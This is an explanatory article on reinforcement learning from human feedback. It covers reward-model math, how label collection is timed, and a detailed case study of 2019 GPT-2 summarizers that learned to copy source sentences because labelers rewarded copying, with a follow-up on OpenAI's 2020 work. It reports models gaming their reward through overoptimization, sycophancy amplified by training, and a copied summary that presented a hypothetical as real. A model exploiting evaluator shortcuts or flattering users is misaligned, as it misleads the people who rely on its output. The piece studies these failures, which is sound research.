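# Behaviors that human labelers rewarded by mistake: cases from models trained on human feedback

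## How human labels train a model, and what fresh labels can correct

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they can recognize good work but can't write a formula for it, as when a model summarizes a news article or answers a question. People compare outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs that score higher. RLHF is a standard stage in turning language models, which generate text, into chat assistants.

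A model trained on human feedback learns what people reward, which can differ from what its developers wanted because people misjudge outputs, take shortcuts or work from incomplete instructions. In 2019, for example, OpenAI researchers found that summarizers built on the language model GPT-2 had learned to copy whole sentences from their sources. Tracing such a behavior to the labelers requires knowing when in training they gave their judgments and how those judgments reached the model.

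### From comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the procedure on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one. They judged less than 1% of what the software did, and a model trained to predict their preferences supplied the reward for the rest. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the same idea to text. Their summarizer produced two million outputs in training, but they collected at most 60,000 human judgments, so a model had to score outputs in place of people.

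Training starts from a language model that can already attempt the task. Given an input x, such as an article to summarize, this model assigns probability ρ(y|x) to an output y. The model being trained is called the *policy*, written π(y|x), and it begins as a copy of ρ.

**In step 1, people compare outputs.** *Labelers*, the people whose judgments serve as training data, read an input with two or more outputs and pick the best. (People who judge outputs only to measure a model are *evaluators*.) Ziegler and colleagues showed four outputs at a time so that labelers could compare more outputs for each source they read. They had tried ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up because two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted as labelers got used to the changing policy.

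**Step 2: a reward model learns to predict the choices.** The *reward model* assigns a single number, r(x, y), to an output. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a labeler prefers one output to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Equal scores mean a coin flip. A difference of ln 4, about 1.39, means that the labeler picks the higher-scoring output 80% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

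loss(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the output the labeler chose, y_l is the one the labeler rejected, and E is the average over all comparisons. If the reward model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 80%, the loss for that comparison is 0.22. If it gives that choice 20%, the loss is 1.61. A sufficiently flexible reward model therefore reaches its lowest loss when its probabilities match the frequencies of the labelers' choices. The formula doesn't include labelers' reasons, so a choice made after careful reading counts as much as one made by skimming.

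**Step 3: the policy trains against the reward model.** The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward outputs that score well. The quantity it raises includes a deduction:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

The logarithm is positive when the policy is more likely than the starting model to produce y. Averaged over the policy's outputs, it equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from ρ, so the deduction is called the *KL penalty*. The developers choose the coefficient β, a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty serves to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to hold it near the outputs on which the reward model was trained.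 When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy produced strings of repeated and run-together words.

One can write down the policy that maximizes the average of R:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the average of R in terms of π* shows why π* maximizes it. For any policy π, the average equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the average is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

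The optimum, π*, is thus the starting model with its probabilities reweighted. For any two outputs, it multiplies the starting odds between them by e raised to the score difference divided by β. A smaller β means a lighter penalty and a stronger reweighting. Training only approximates π*. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the optimum on a task where they knew the reward exactly. After two million outputs, the policies still fell significantly short, but longer training largely closed the gap.

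### When people give the labels

The three steps don't specify which version of the policy should write the outputs that labelers compare. In *offline collection*, as Ziegler and colleagues ran it, the starting model writes every output. People label these outputs, the reward model trains once, and the policy then trains to the end without further human input. In *live collection*, people keep labeling the current policy's outputs while it trains. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a live run, each time on all the labels gathered so far. They scheduled more of the labeling early, so three quarters of the labels due after the start of training had to be in by the halfway point.

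*Batched collection* lies between these. Developers gather a large round of labels, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, and then gather another round that includes the new policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way. They call their batches "offline", but Ziegler and colleagues use that word only for labels on the starting model's outputs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a hybrid in which Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly every week and gave the new policies to its crowdworkers. They call this "online", though the labels arrived in weekly rounds.

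Old labels become misleading because training leads the policy to produce kinds of output that the labelers never saw. Suppose the starting model's short summaries tend to leave out the main point. A reward model trained on labels for that model's summaries may learn to prefer length, and on those summaries it will predict the labelers' judgments well. The policy then learns to write longer summaries. Among these new summaries, length no longer goes with completeness, but the reward model still scores longer ones higher.

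Christiano and colleagues saw this effect when they collected labels only at the beginning of training. In Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

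Collecting more labels on the starting model's outputs may not make the reward model accurate on the changed policy's outputs. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama prove this for reward models that cannot represent the labelers' preferences exactly, which they take to be the usual case. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and training puts them where there is little labeled data. The reward model that best fits the starting model's outputs is generally not the one that best fits the changed policy's outputs, even with unlimited data. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that a starting model mostly produces low-value outputs, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the high-scoring outputs that the policy is learning to produce.

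Live labels are hard to manage, though. Ziegler and colleagues report that a bug in any one of the interleaved processes stopped the whole run, and that by the time they had identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices might already have trained the reward model. They therefore planned to collect labels in batches. Other properties of labels matter besides freshness. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) examines a related method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Comparisons between the policy's own current outputs did not always work best, and the paper points to the diversity and quality of the outputs as factors also.

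### Two gaps between the score and the goal

A policy can get a high score for a bad output in two ways. The reward model may have mispredicted the labelers, who would have rejected the output had they seen it. Or it may have predicted them correctly, but the labelers favor something the developers did not want. The extreme form of the first problem is *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising while people's preference for the outputs falls. Stiennon and colleagues measured this in their summarizers.

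Fresh labels can narrow the gap between the reward model and the labelers, because they add people's judgments of the outputs the reward model now has to score to its training data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labeling and training with small models. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round, but the gains tapered off after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant they tried. Their "labeler", however, was itself a reward model, with seven billion parameters, and its score was also their measure of success. Labelers and developers cannot disagree in that design, so the experiment is good evidence about errors in the reward models trained on the labels, but not about errors in the labels.

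Ackermann and colleagues obtained part of the same benefit without new labels. They gave more weight to old comparisons whose outputs the current policy was likely to produce, and the resulting policies beat standard RLHF on a summarization task and a chatbot task. Reweighting does not change which output the labelers preferred, so it does not correct preferences that the developers regret.

Fresh labels from the same people under the same instructions will differ from what developers want in the same way as the old ones, so collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the unwanted preference. Checking labelers against each other doesn't help when they have the same bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that labelers who share working conditions may share the resulting bias, and that quality control based on their agreement will then miss it.

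The same problem affects evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to judge a trained model with the workforce that labeled its training data. A good result shows that the policy fits those people's preferences, but not whether those preferences were right. To find out how much of the fault lies with the labelers, developers need an outside standard, such as their own reading of a sample or a known correct answer. It is harder to say when labelers were wrong if the developers let them set the standard, as Bai and colleagues mostly did by letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

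### An illustration with copied summaries

The following invented numbers show how a moderate preference can become a near-universal behavior. A starting model copies sentences from the source in 10% of its summaries and paraphrases in the rest. The developers want paraphrases, but labelers shown one of each choose the copy 4 times in 5. Assume that the reward model predicts this rate exactly, and that it gives all copies one score and all paraphrases another. Copies then score ln 4 higher than paraphrases.

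The odds of copying start at 1 to 9. Training to the optimum multiplies them by 4^(1/β).

| β | Odds of copying multiply by | Share of summaries copied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 | 99.999% |

At β = 0.5 the odds become 16 to 9, and about 64% of summaries are copies. At β = 0.1 the odds rise about a million-fold from their starting value, and nearly every summary is a copy, although labelers would still choose the paraphrase one time in five. Ziegler and colleagues used coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 for their summarizers, but they also rescaled the reward model's scores, so their coefficients are not directly comparable to the β values in this table.

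Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general rule for a different behavior, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Training amplifies a behavior when the outputs that show it have a higher average exponential weight than the outputs that don't. It cannot amplify a behavior that the starting model never shows. To test the prediction, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each of a set of questions containing a user's error. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This links the behavior to the reward scores but does not trace the scores to particular labelers.

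Suppose the developers in the illustration collect fresh labels from the β = 0.5 policy. About 46% of random pairs contain one copy and one paraphrase. Labelers again choose the copy 4 times in 5, so the retrained reward model again scores it ln 4 higher. If the next round of training restarts from the original model, copying returns to 64%. If it continues from the current policy and measures the penalty from there, one of the options that Wolf and colleagues describe, the odds of copying rise another 16-fold and its share reaches 97%. Having three labelers vote on each pair makes the problem worse by increasing the score difference, because if each independently picks the copy 80% of the time, the majority picks it 90% of the time.

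At β = 0.1, only about one random pair in 58,000 still contains both kinds of summary. Shapira and colleagues point out that only mixed pairs can shift the score of one kind of output relative to the other. Once all the sampled summaries are copies, labelers can no longer choose a paraphrase, even if they have changed their minds. Developers can still create mixed pairs by adding outputs from other sources, as Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries from the starting model and from human writers. But labelers who still prefer the copy will choose it again, and the score difference will shift only when their instructions, their training or the labelers themselves change.

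## GPT-2 summarizers that learned to copy, 2019

In a September 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on four writing tasks, using the same procedure and outside labelers for each. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style, and these went about as the researchers had hoped. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones people had written for the same sources, but the researchers disagreed.

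### Model, labelers and instructions

The researchers used the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which OpenAI had trained on text from the web. The Reddit posts came from a dataset called TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", which posters write before a summary of their own post. The articles came from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Both datasets include *reference summaries* written by people. The researchers cut each source to at most 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and added "TL;DR:" at the end, and the policy then wrote up to 75 tokens. During training, a summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th token got a fixed score of −1, which pushed the policy toward summaries of similar length.

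The main runs started directly from GPT-2, with no training on example summaries, and used 60,000 labels for each dataset. For comparison, the researchers trained GPT-2 to imitate the reference summaries and ran RLHF again from the resulting *supervised model*. Other runs used 15,000 or 30,000 labels, or 60,000 labels collected offline. The simplest baseline was *lead-3*, which uses the first three sentences of the source as the summary.

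The labelers worked for Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. For each source they saw four summaries and picked the best. The researchers set a schedule for how many labels had to be in before the policy wrote its nth summary of the two million in a run:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training began, and N is the total. If labels fell behind the schedule, training paused. Half of the labels due during the run had to arrive in the first 29% of training, and only 1% were due in the last tenth. The 19 retrainings of the reward model were evenly spaced by number of labels, so they were also concentrated near the start. Each retraining started again from GPT-2.

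The software sent labelers sets of four summaries at a steady rate, two from the starting model and two from the current policy. The researchers used these sets to track progress, but could also add them to the reward model's training data. Because the starting model seldom copied, the sets let labelers vote against copies even once the policy was copying nearly all the time. They seem to have done so rarely, since the policy beat the starting model on 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles in the final evaluation.

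The researchers gave labelers short instructions. For Reddit posts, they told labelers that a good summary is useful in general, accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the text. For news, they added that a summary is bad if it includes quotations that don't appear verbatim in the article. Neither set of instructions had a rule about copying. Labelers also learned from about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had labeled, so the written rules don't fully define the task they learned.

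The researchers describe these instructions inconsistently. In discussing the results, they write that they told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but the published instructions have no rule about redundancy. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they had "only asked them to ensure accuracy". Yet the instructions also asked for the important points, so a labeler had grounds to reject a copied sentence that missed the point of the text. The rule about quotations may have made copying more attractive in news, since copying a sentence can't introduce a misquotation. Copying was more extensive in news, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute this to the rule.

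### How much the summarizers copied

OpenAI published the share of summary sentences that do not appear in the source, and the copying rates below are 100% minus that share. For the accuracy figures, the researchers read 30 summaries per dataset and counted those that contained only statements the source supports.

| Summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
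|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (human-written) | 1.1% | 3.3% | – | – |
| GPT-2 before training | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| RLHF from GPT-2 | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| RLHF from the supervised model | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Ziegler and colleagues call the policies in the third row "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. The news policy began its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but the rate fell to 1.4% when the article opened with a label and a colon, such as "Winner:". The Reddit policy's rate was 28%, falling to 0.2% for posts that opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". The researchers note that GPT-2 also skipped such openings before any fine-tuning, so the reward model may have contributed only a preference for copies.

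The published samples include copied summaries that left out details or misled. For a news article about a new Google phone service, the copier took two sentences from near the top, which said that Google wanted to be a mobile carrier and had unveiled a service that switches between Wi-Fi and cellular networks. Both were true to the article but left out the service's name and price, which the reference summary included. In a Reddit post about voting machines, the writer gave a made-up example, introduced by "E.g.", in which a machine counts 120 votes and officials report 100. The copier dropped the "E.g." and presented the example as a real event. The poster's own summary was that nobody yet knew what the problem was.

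RLHF led to much less copying when it started from the supervised model instead of plain GPT-2, and the paper does not explain why. On Reddit, the supervised model copied about as rarely as GPT-2 at the start, 3.1% of sentences against 3.7%, but RLHF raised its rate only to 6%. On news, it started out copying twice as often as GPT-2 but finished at 30%, far below the 98% reached by the model trained from GPT-2. RLHF from GPT-2 raised the odds of copying a sentence about 64-fold on Reddit and 430-fold on news, while RLHF from the supervised model raised them about twofold on both. How often a model copies before RLHF is therefore a poor guide to how often it will copy afterward. Labelers from the same workforce, given the same instructions, can also lead to quite different amounts of copying.

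When evaluators from Scale compared the two kinds of policy directly, they preferred the one that copied nearly everything, on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. The milder outcome therefore doesn't mean that labelers liked copying less in those runs.

### What the labelers preferred

For the final evaluation, the researchers drew 1,024 sources from each dataset, showed each pair of summaries to three people at Scale, and let the majority decide. The evaluators had the same instructions as the labelers.

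| Comparison | First one preferred, Reddit | First one preferred, news |
|---|---|---|
| Copier vs. supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Copier vs. RLHF from the supervised model | 80% | 74% |
| Copier vs. reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Copier vs. lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 vs. reference summaries | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 vs. RLHF from the supervised model | 75% | 85% |

Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, a result Ziegler and colleagues call "worrisome". They had trained the model on feedback from the same workforce that graded it. A program that needs no training and prints the first three sentences of the source text did slightly better.

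These results make it unlikely that the copying came from an error in the reward model, because labelers liked the copies when they saw them. The reward model had correctly predicted the labelers' preference, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

The comparison with lead-3, a baseline that copies the source's first three sentences, is the exception. If labelers preferred lead-3, a policy that fully satisfied them would have copied those sentences more often than the fine-tuned model did. The reward model may have missed this part of their preference, or training may have stopped short of the optimum. The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original GPT-2, may also have limited copying, since GPT-2 rarely began a summary with the source's first words.

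### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

One of Ziegler and colleagues' two explanations is that the policy learned to copy because copying kept its summaries accurate. The researchers had told labelers to reject invented content. GPT-2 occasionally copied before fine-tuning, and its copies were true to the source, so labelers chose them and training made copying more common. On this account, the labelers roughly followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

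Before fine-tuning, four in five of GPT-2's summaries contained a claim that the source didn't support. The supervised model paraphrased fluently but often swapped names or merged sentences into something false. The models that learned to copy were accurate much more often. On Reddit, 26 of 30 summaries were accurate, compared with 8 for the supervised model, and on news 29 were, compared with 19. Chance doesn't easily explain either gap, even with only 30 summaries. The paper's text gives the copiers' accuracy as 90% and 95%, while its own counts come to 87% and 97%, but this difference is minor compared with the gaps between the models.

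The run that started from the supervised model also supports this explanation. It too used 60,000 labels from people told to reject made-up content. The number of accurate summaries went from 8 to 11 out of 30 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news, changes that could easily be chance. Training on these labels had not made a model of this size paraphrase accurately. The reward model, built on the same GPT-2, may also have been too weak to check a paraphrase against its source, though it could recognize a copied sentence. If so, training could improve accuracy only through copying, however highly labelers rated good paraphrases.

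Accuracy can explain why labelers preferred the copier to every other model in the comparison, since the others all made things up, but not why they preferred it to the human-written reference summaries. OpenAI reports that the researchers also read the reference summaries and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. A careful labeler who cared about accuracy and the important points should have chosen the reference summary more often than 4% of the time on Reddit and 16% on news. However, the researchers give no count for the reference summaries, so this conclusion rests on their general impression.

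### Copying as the easiest thing to check

The other explanation is that labelers looked for copying because it saved time. A person can verify a copied sentence by finding the same words in the source, but has to read and understand the source to verify a paraphrase. OpenAI describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it" and points out that labelers want to work as quickly as possible.

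Such a shortcut would explain why the reference summaries lost, since about 97% of their sentences in news and 99% on Reddit have no exact match in the source. It would also explain the result for lead-3, because a labeler can check the first three sentences at a glance but must search for a sentence copied from the middle. Accuracy alone would not explain why labelers preferred lead-3 to a copier that was already right about 90% of the time.

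The evidence for the shortcut is indirect. The researchers inferred it from its results, and did not report timing labelers' choices or asking them how they chose. They wrote in the paper's abstract that the policies "may be exploiting" simple heuristics, and in the post that they are "likely exploiting" them. Several other features of the comparison would also have put the reference summaries at a disadvantage.

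Some of those summaries were bad, because Reddit users wrote them for fun or in a hurry. One that the researchers drew at random reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". It accompanies a musician's long post reflecting on a singer's work. The copying model output the opening sentences of the post's second paragraph, which a conscientious labeler could well prefer.

Length may have mattered too. The seven-word summary above was compared with output from a policy trained to write 55 to 75 tokens, and a longer summary has room for more of the important points. The paper has no comparison that holds length fixed.

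Labelers may also have seen less of the source than the people who wrote the reference summaries. The researchers cut sources to 500 tokens. They write that they cut at a line break to make the task more natural for people, which implies that labelers read the shortened version. If a reference summary mentioned something from the missing part of an article, a labeler who followed the instructions would have counted it as not in the text.

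Labelers may also have had good reasons to prefer lead-3. Its sentences follow on from one another, and news writers tend to put the main facts first. On news, lead-3 also scored higher than any model the researchers trained on two of the three versions of ROUGE, a standard measure of the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. This makes the labelers' preference look less like a mistake on news. The case is weaker for Reddit, where a post may take a while to get to its subject.

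Both explanations can be partly right. Accuracy would have led labelers to prefer copies to the bad paraphrases of other models, and the shortcut would have led them to prefer copies to good paraphrases by people. The summarization runs can't show how much each contributed, because they all used the same instructions and differed only in the starting model, the number of labels and how the researchers collected them.

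With a new rule against copying, the researchers could have learned whether labelers could steer the policy away from it, but not why labelers had chosen copies before. To find out why, they could have asked labelers to choose between a copy and an accurate paraphrase of the same length and content. Labelers who cared only about accuracy would have chosen each about half the time, while those checking for copies would have chosen the copy.

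### What the agreement figures add

Agreement among labelers also hints at whether they were careless or shared a preference that the researchers lacked. During data collection, five labelers answered each query in a random 5% sample. Ziegler and colleagues later sampled 100 of these queries for each of two tasks, cheerful continuations and Reddit summaries, and had two of the researchers label each one. Each query had four options, so random choices would agree 25% of the time.

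It helps to work out what carelessness alone would look like. Suppose a labeler judges as a researcher would with probability q and otherwise picks at random. If two researchers agree with each other at a rate A, then

agreement of a researcher with a labeler = 0.25 + q(A − 0.25)

agreement of two labelers = 0.25 + q²(A − 0.25)

Because q² is smaller than q, careless labelers agree with each other less often than they agree with the researchers. The first formula gives q from the measured rates, and the second uses q to predict how often two labelers agree. The last row below is that prediction, and the other rows come from the paper's appendix.

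| Agreement | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Two labelers, if carelessness were the only difference | 35% | 30% |

Carelessness could almost entirely explain how often labelers agreed with each other on cheerful continuations. On summaries, carelessness alone would have led them to agree 30% of the time, but they agreed 46% of the time. The labelers seem to have had something in common that the researchers didn't share, as one would expect if many of them used the same shortcut.

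The paper is inconsistent about these numbers. According to the main text, the researchers agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The appendix gives those figures as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. If the two rows in the appendix were swapped by mistake, then the expected agreement between two careless labelers on summaries would be 37%, and the observed figure would be 38%. There would then be a sign of a shared preference in the continuations but not in the summaries. The paper gives no way to tell which version is correct.

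Even if the appendix is right, the agreement figures are only loosely related to copying. All 100 queries for each task used outputs from the starting model, and only about one sentence in 27 of its Reddit summaries was a copy. Labelers could have shared a preference for something else, such as length or fluent wording. The researchers reported no agreement figures for outputs from the models that learned to copy, or for news, where copying was most extreme.

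The task was so hard that two researchers who had designed it together disagreed about the best summary 39% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to the trade-offs a labeler has to make when all four summaries have some fault, such as when one is inaccurate and another is incomplete. This ambiguity made poor labelers hard to spot, since an honest labeler would often disagree with the researchers too.

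### Whether live collection was to blame

The researchers put part of the blame on their own decision to collect labels live. They write that this made quality control harder, so they failed to detect and penalize the labelers' habit of checking for copies. According to OpenAI, labelers typically had to return a label about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the summaries. Scale had to rebuild its usual checks to work at that speed, and the researchers often learned of a drop in quality only after a run had ended.

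Scale's checks on its labelers grew weaker during a training run. The company first taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers. When several of them agreed on the best of four summaries, that item became a test question, which Scale mixed with real ones to screen its freelance workers. All of the test summaries came from the starting model, so freelancers couldn't tell test questions from real ones at first, but the two began to look different as the policy changed. A freelancer could then work carefully on the test questions and judge the real summaries by whether they copied. Passing also depended on agreeing with the trusted labelers, so the tests would not have caught a shortcut that those labelers used themselves. Scale sometimes compared labels with a small number from the researchers, which would have been a better safeguard.

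Live collection plausibly contributed to the copying, but no experiment shows that it did. In the offline run, by comparison, labelers saw only summaries from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues write in the paper's introduction that labelers preferred the live-trained Reddit policy to the offline one 71% of the time, but the figures in their results table are 64% for Reddit and 65% for news. They do not explain the difference between the two Reddit figures.

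The offline run does not test whether rushing led labelers to look for copies. The researchers had expected live collection to be crucial, so they collected the offline labels with the same fast turnaround. The runs differ in which summaries labelers saw, but labelers worked under much the same time pressure in both.

Neither the paper's text nor the post gives a copying rate for the offline policies. In a figure caption, the researchers describe the live-trained policies with 60,000 labels as the ones that copy most, and they found that the offline Reddit policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. Both remarks suggest that the offline policy copied less. If so, collecting labels during training increased the copying, as one would expect if labelers liked copies. Labelers saw few copies in the offline run but more and more in the live run, so the live run's reward model had plenty of evidence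 of how strongly people preferred them.

The advantage of live collection is uncertain. On news, the live-trained policy beat the offline one by about three points of average ROUGE, but the researchers warn in a footnote that the gap may be largely noise, because training runs varied a good deal and they could not afford to repeat each one with human labels. Variation between runs also limits the human evaluations. Each comparison used 1,024 sources, so the choice of sources moves a result by only a point or two, and labelers did prefer that particular live-trained policy to that particular offline one. But labelers also preferred the Reddit policy with 30,000 labels to the one with 60,000, on 60% of posts, and on news the policy with 15,000 labels narrowly beat the one with 60,000. A single pair of runs is weak evidence about the collection method when doubling the labels can seem to make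 a policy worse.

The style tasks provide a partial control. Scale's labelers worked on these too, and live and offline collection gave nearly equal results. Labelers split 50–50 between the two policies for cheerfulness and 52–48 in favor of live collection for vivid description. The researchers reported no unwanted shortcut, though their samples suggest that training easily settles on a simple cue. In all three random continuations of a scene at a police station, the trained policy had the constable smile. This was a fair way to produce the happy text labelers had asked for. Labelers could also judge a single sentence of 24 tokens or less without comparing it to a long source, so they had little reason to take shortcuts.

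Live data collection probably contributed to the copying by making the labelers' preference easy to learn and hard for the researchers to inspect. There is no good evidence that it created the preference.

### The case for batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that researchers should collect labels in batches, with a new round after each training run. The reward model would still learn about changes in the policy's behavior, though later than if labels were collected during training.

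Collecting labels in batches would mainly allow more time to check them. Scale could take days to check a label, and researchers could read a sample of the choices before any of them reached the policy. Separate stages are also easier to debug. In the live system, the researchers often had to switch to offline training for a while to investigate a fault. With batches, they could work on the reward model by itself and retrain it from scratch on everything collected so far, which takes little compute because there are always far fewer human labels than policy outputs.

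More time to check labels helps only if someone checks them against the right standard, not just against the choices of other labelers who favor copies. The researchers had a better standard in their own labels, which they routinely made to see how their models were doing. They were uneasy about publishing those results and left out all but the accuracy counts.

The researchers also suggested asking labelers an easier question. Instead of choosing among four flawed summaries, a labeler could describe what is wrong with one or propose a correction. Two labelers who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real, so honest work becomes easier to recognize. The answers would also have given the researchers a written record of labelers' objections, which a choice alone does not provide.

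OpenAI collected labels in batches a year later, as planned, but the new project cannot be used to measure how much harm live collection had done, because Stiennon and colleagues also changed how they managed labelers. They gave labelers paid training and kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. A commenter on nostalgebraist's blog post *on learning to summarize*, which covers both projects, guessed that better labels and a larger model accounted for most of the improvement.

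### A reversed reward

During the same project, a programming error trained a model to write what labelers liked least. The model was supposed to write cheerful text, and the researchers had told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive passages as strongly negative, even if they were upbeat. Someone then reorganized the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

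Reversing the sign of the whole quantity that training maximizes would usually produce gibberish, because the KL penalty would become a bonus for moving away from natural language. Ziegler and colleagues report that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself. The two reversals presumably canceled out for the penalty, so it still kept the policy close to ordinary English while the reward pushed it toward the worst content. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it was over.

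The labelers were not at fault here. They had followed a clear instruction, and the reward model had learned from them that explicit text was bad. If labels were still being collected, careful labeling would have made matters worse, because each rejection would have lowered the reward model's score for such text and so raised the reversed reward. With the summarizers, the problem came from the labelers' choices, which the software passed on correctly.

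The researchers suggested a safeguard like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets a worker stop the production line. Any labeler could have used one to end the reversed run, since the output was obviously wrong. It would not have stopped the summarizers from copying, because the labelers themselves were choosing the copied summaries.

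## Summarization with batched labels and trained labelers, 2020 and 2021

In September 2020, a year after the GPT-2 summarizers that copied from the source text, Stiennon and colleagues published OpenAI's second attempt at training summarizers on human labels. The new policies copied about as much as the supervised models they started from. Labelers preferred the policies' summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones, and this time the researchers broadly agreed with the labelers. However, the policies learned to write longer summaries, and when the researchers optimized a policy too strongly against a reward model, its summaries became nearly unreadable.

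### What the researchers changed

The researchers defined the goal as summaries of under 48 tokens that were as good as possible in their own judgment. They hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. A labeler who disagreed with the researchers was therefore wrong by definition, except where the researchers disagreed among themselves.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
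| When people labeled | During training | In batches between training runs |
| Labelers' task | Pick the best of four summaries | Compare two, on a nine-point scale |
| Labelers hired through | Scale AI | Scale AI, Lionbridge and the freelancing site Upwork |
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 or 6.7 billion |
| Main runs started from | GPT-2 | A supervised model |
| Reddit reference summaries | Some only a few words long | 24 to 48 tokens |
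| Training labels for news | Yes | No |

During paid training, new labelers worked through a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers then answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and discussed disagreements in occasional video calls. They dismissed the weakest labelers as the project went on. They paid labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison, which reduced the incentive to look for shortcuts, though labelers still had to meet a minimum speed.

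Labelers also began reading each summary and writing down what it seemed to mean before they saw the post. The researchers found that this revealed ambiguities labelers might miss if they had already read the post. It probably also made it harder to judge a summary by matching its words to the post's, since labelers had to interpret the summary first.

The new instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, concision and matching its style. Like the 2019 instructions, the published excerpt has no rule about copying. But a labeler who followed it had a strong reason to reject a copied opening sentence that missed the point, because capturing the essence ranked above accuracy.

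### Four rounds of labels

The researchers trained four successive reward models, called rm1 to rm4, each on all the labels collected by then. The counts below are sums of the rows in the paper's list of training data. They come to slightly less than the 64,832 comparisons OpenAI released.

| Reward model | Comparisons in total | New kinds of summary in this round | Comparisons that include an RLHF policy's summary |
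|---|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 10,790 | Human-written summaries and a small supervised model's | 0 |
| rm2 | 41,914 | Larger supervised models, best of 8 | 0 |
| rm3 | 47,145 | Best of 63, first RLHF policy | 2,599 (6%) |
| rm4 | 64,709 | RLHF policies trained against rm3, best of up to 512 | 14,680 (23%) |

"Best of 8" means the supervised model wrote eight summaries and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward-model score. This lets labelers see what kind of summary the reward model scores highly without the researchers having to train a policy.

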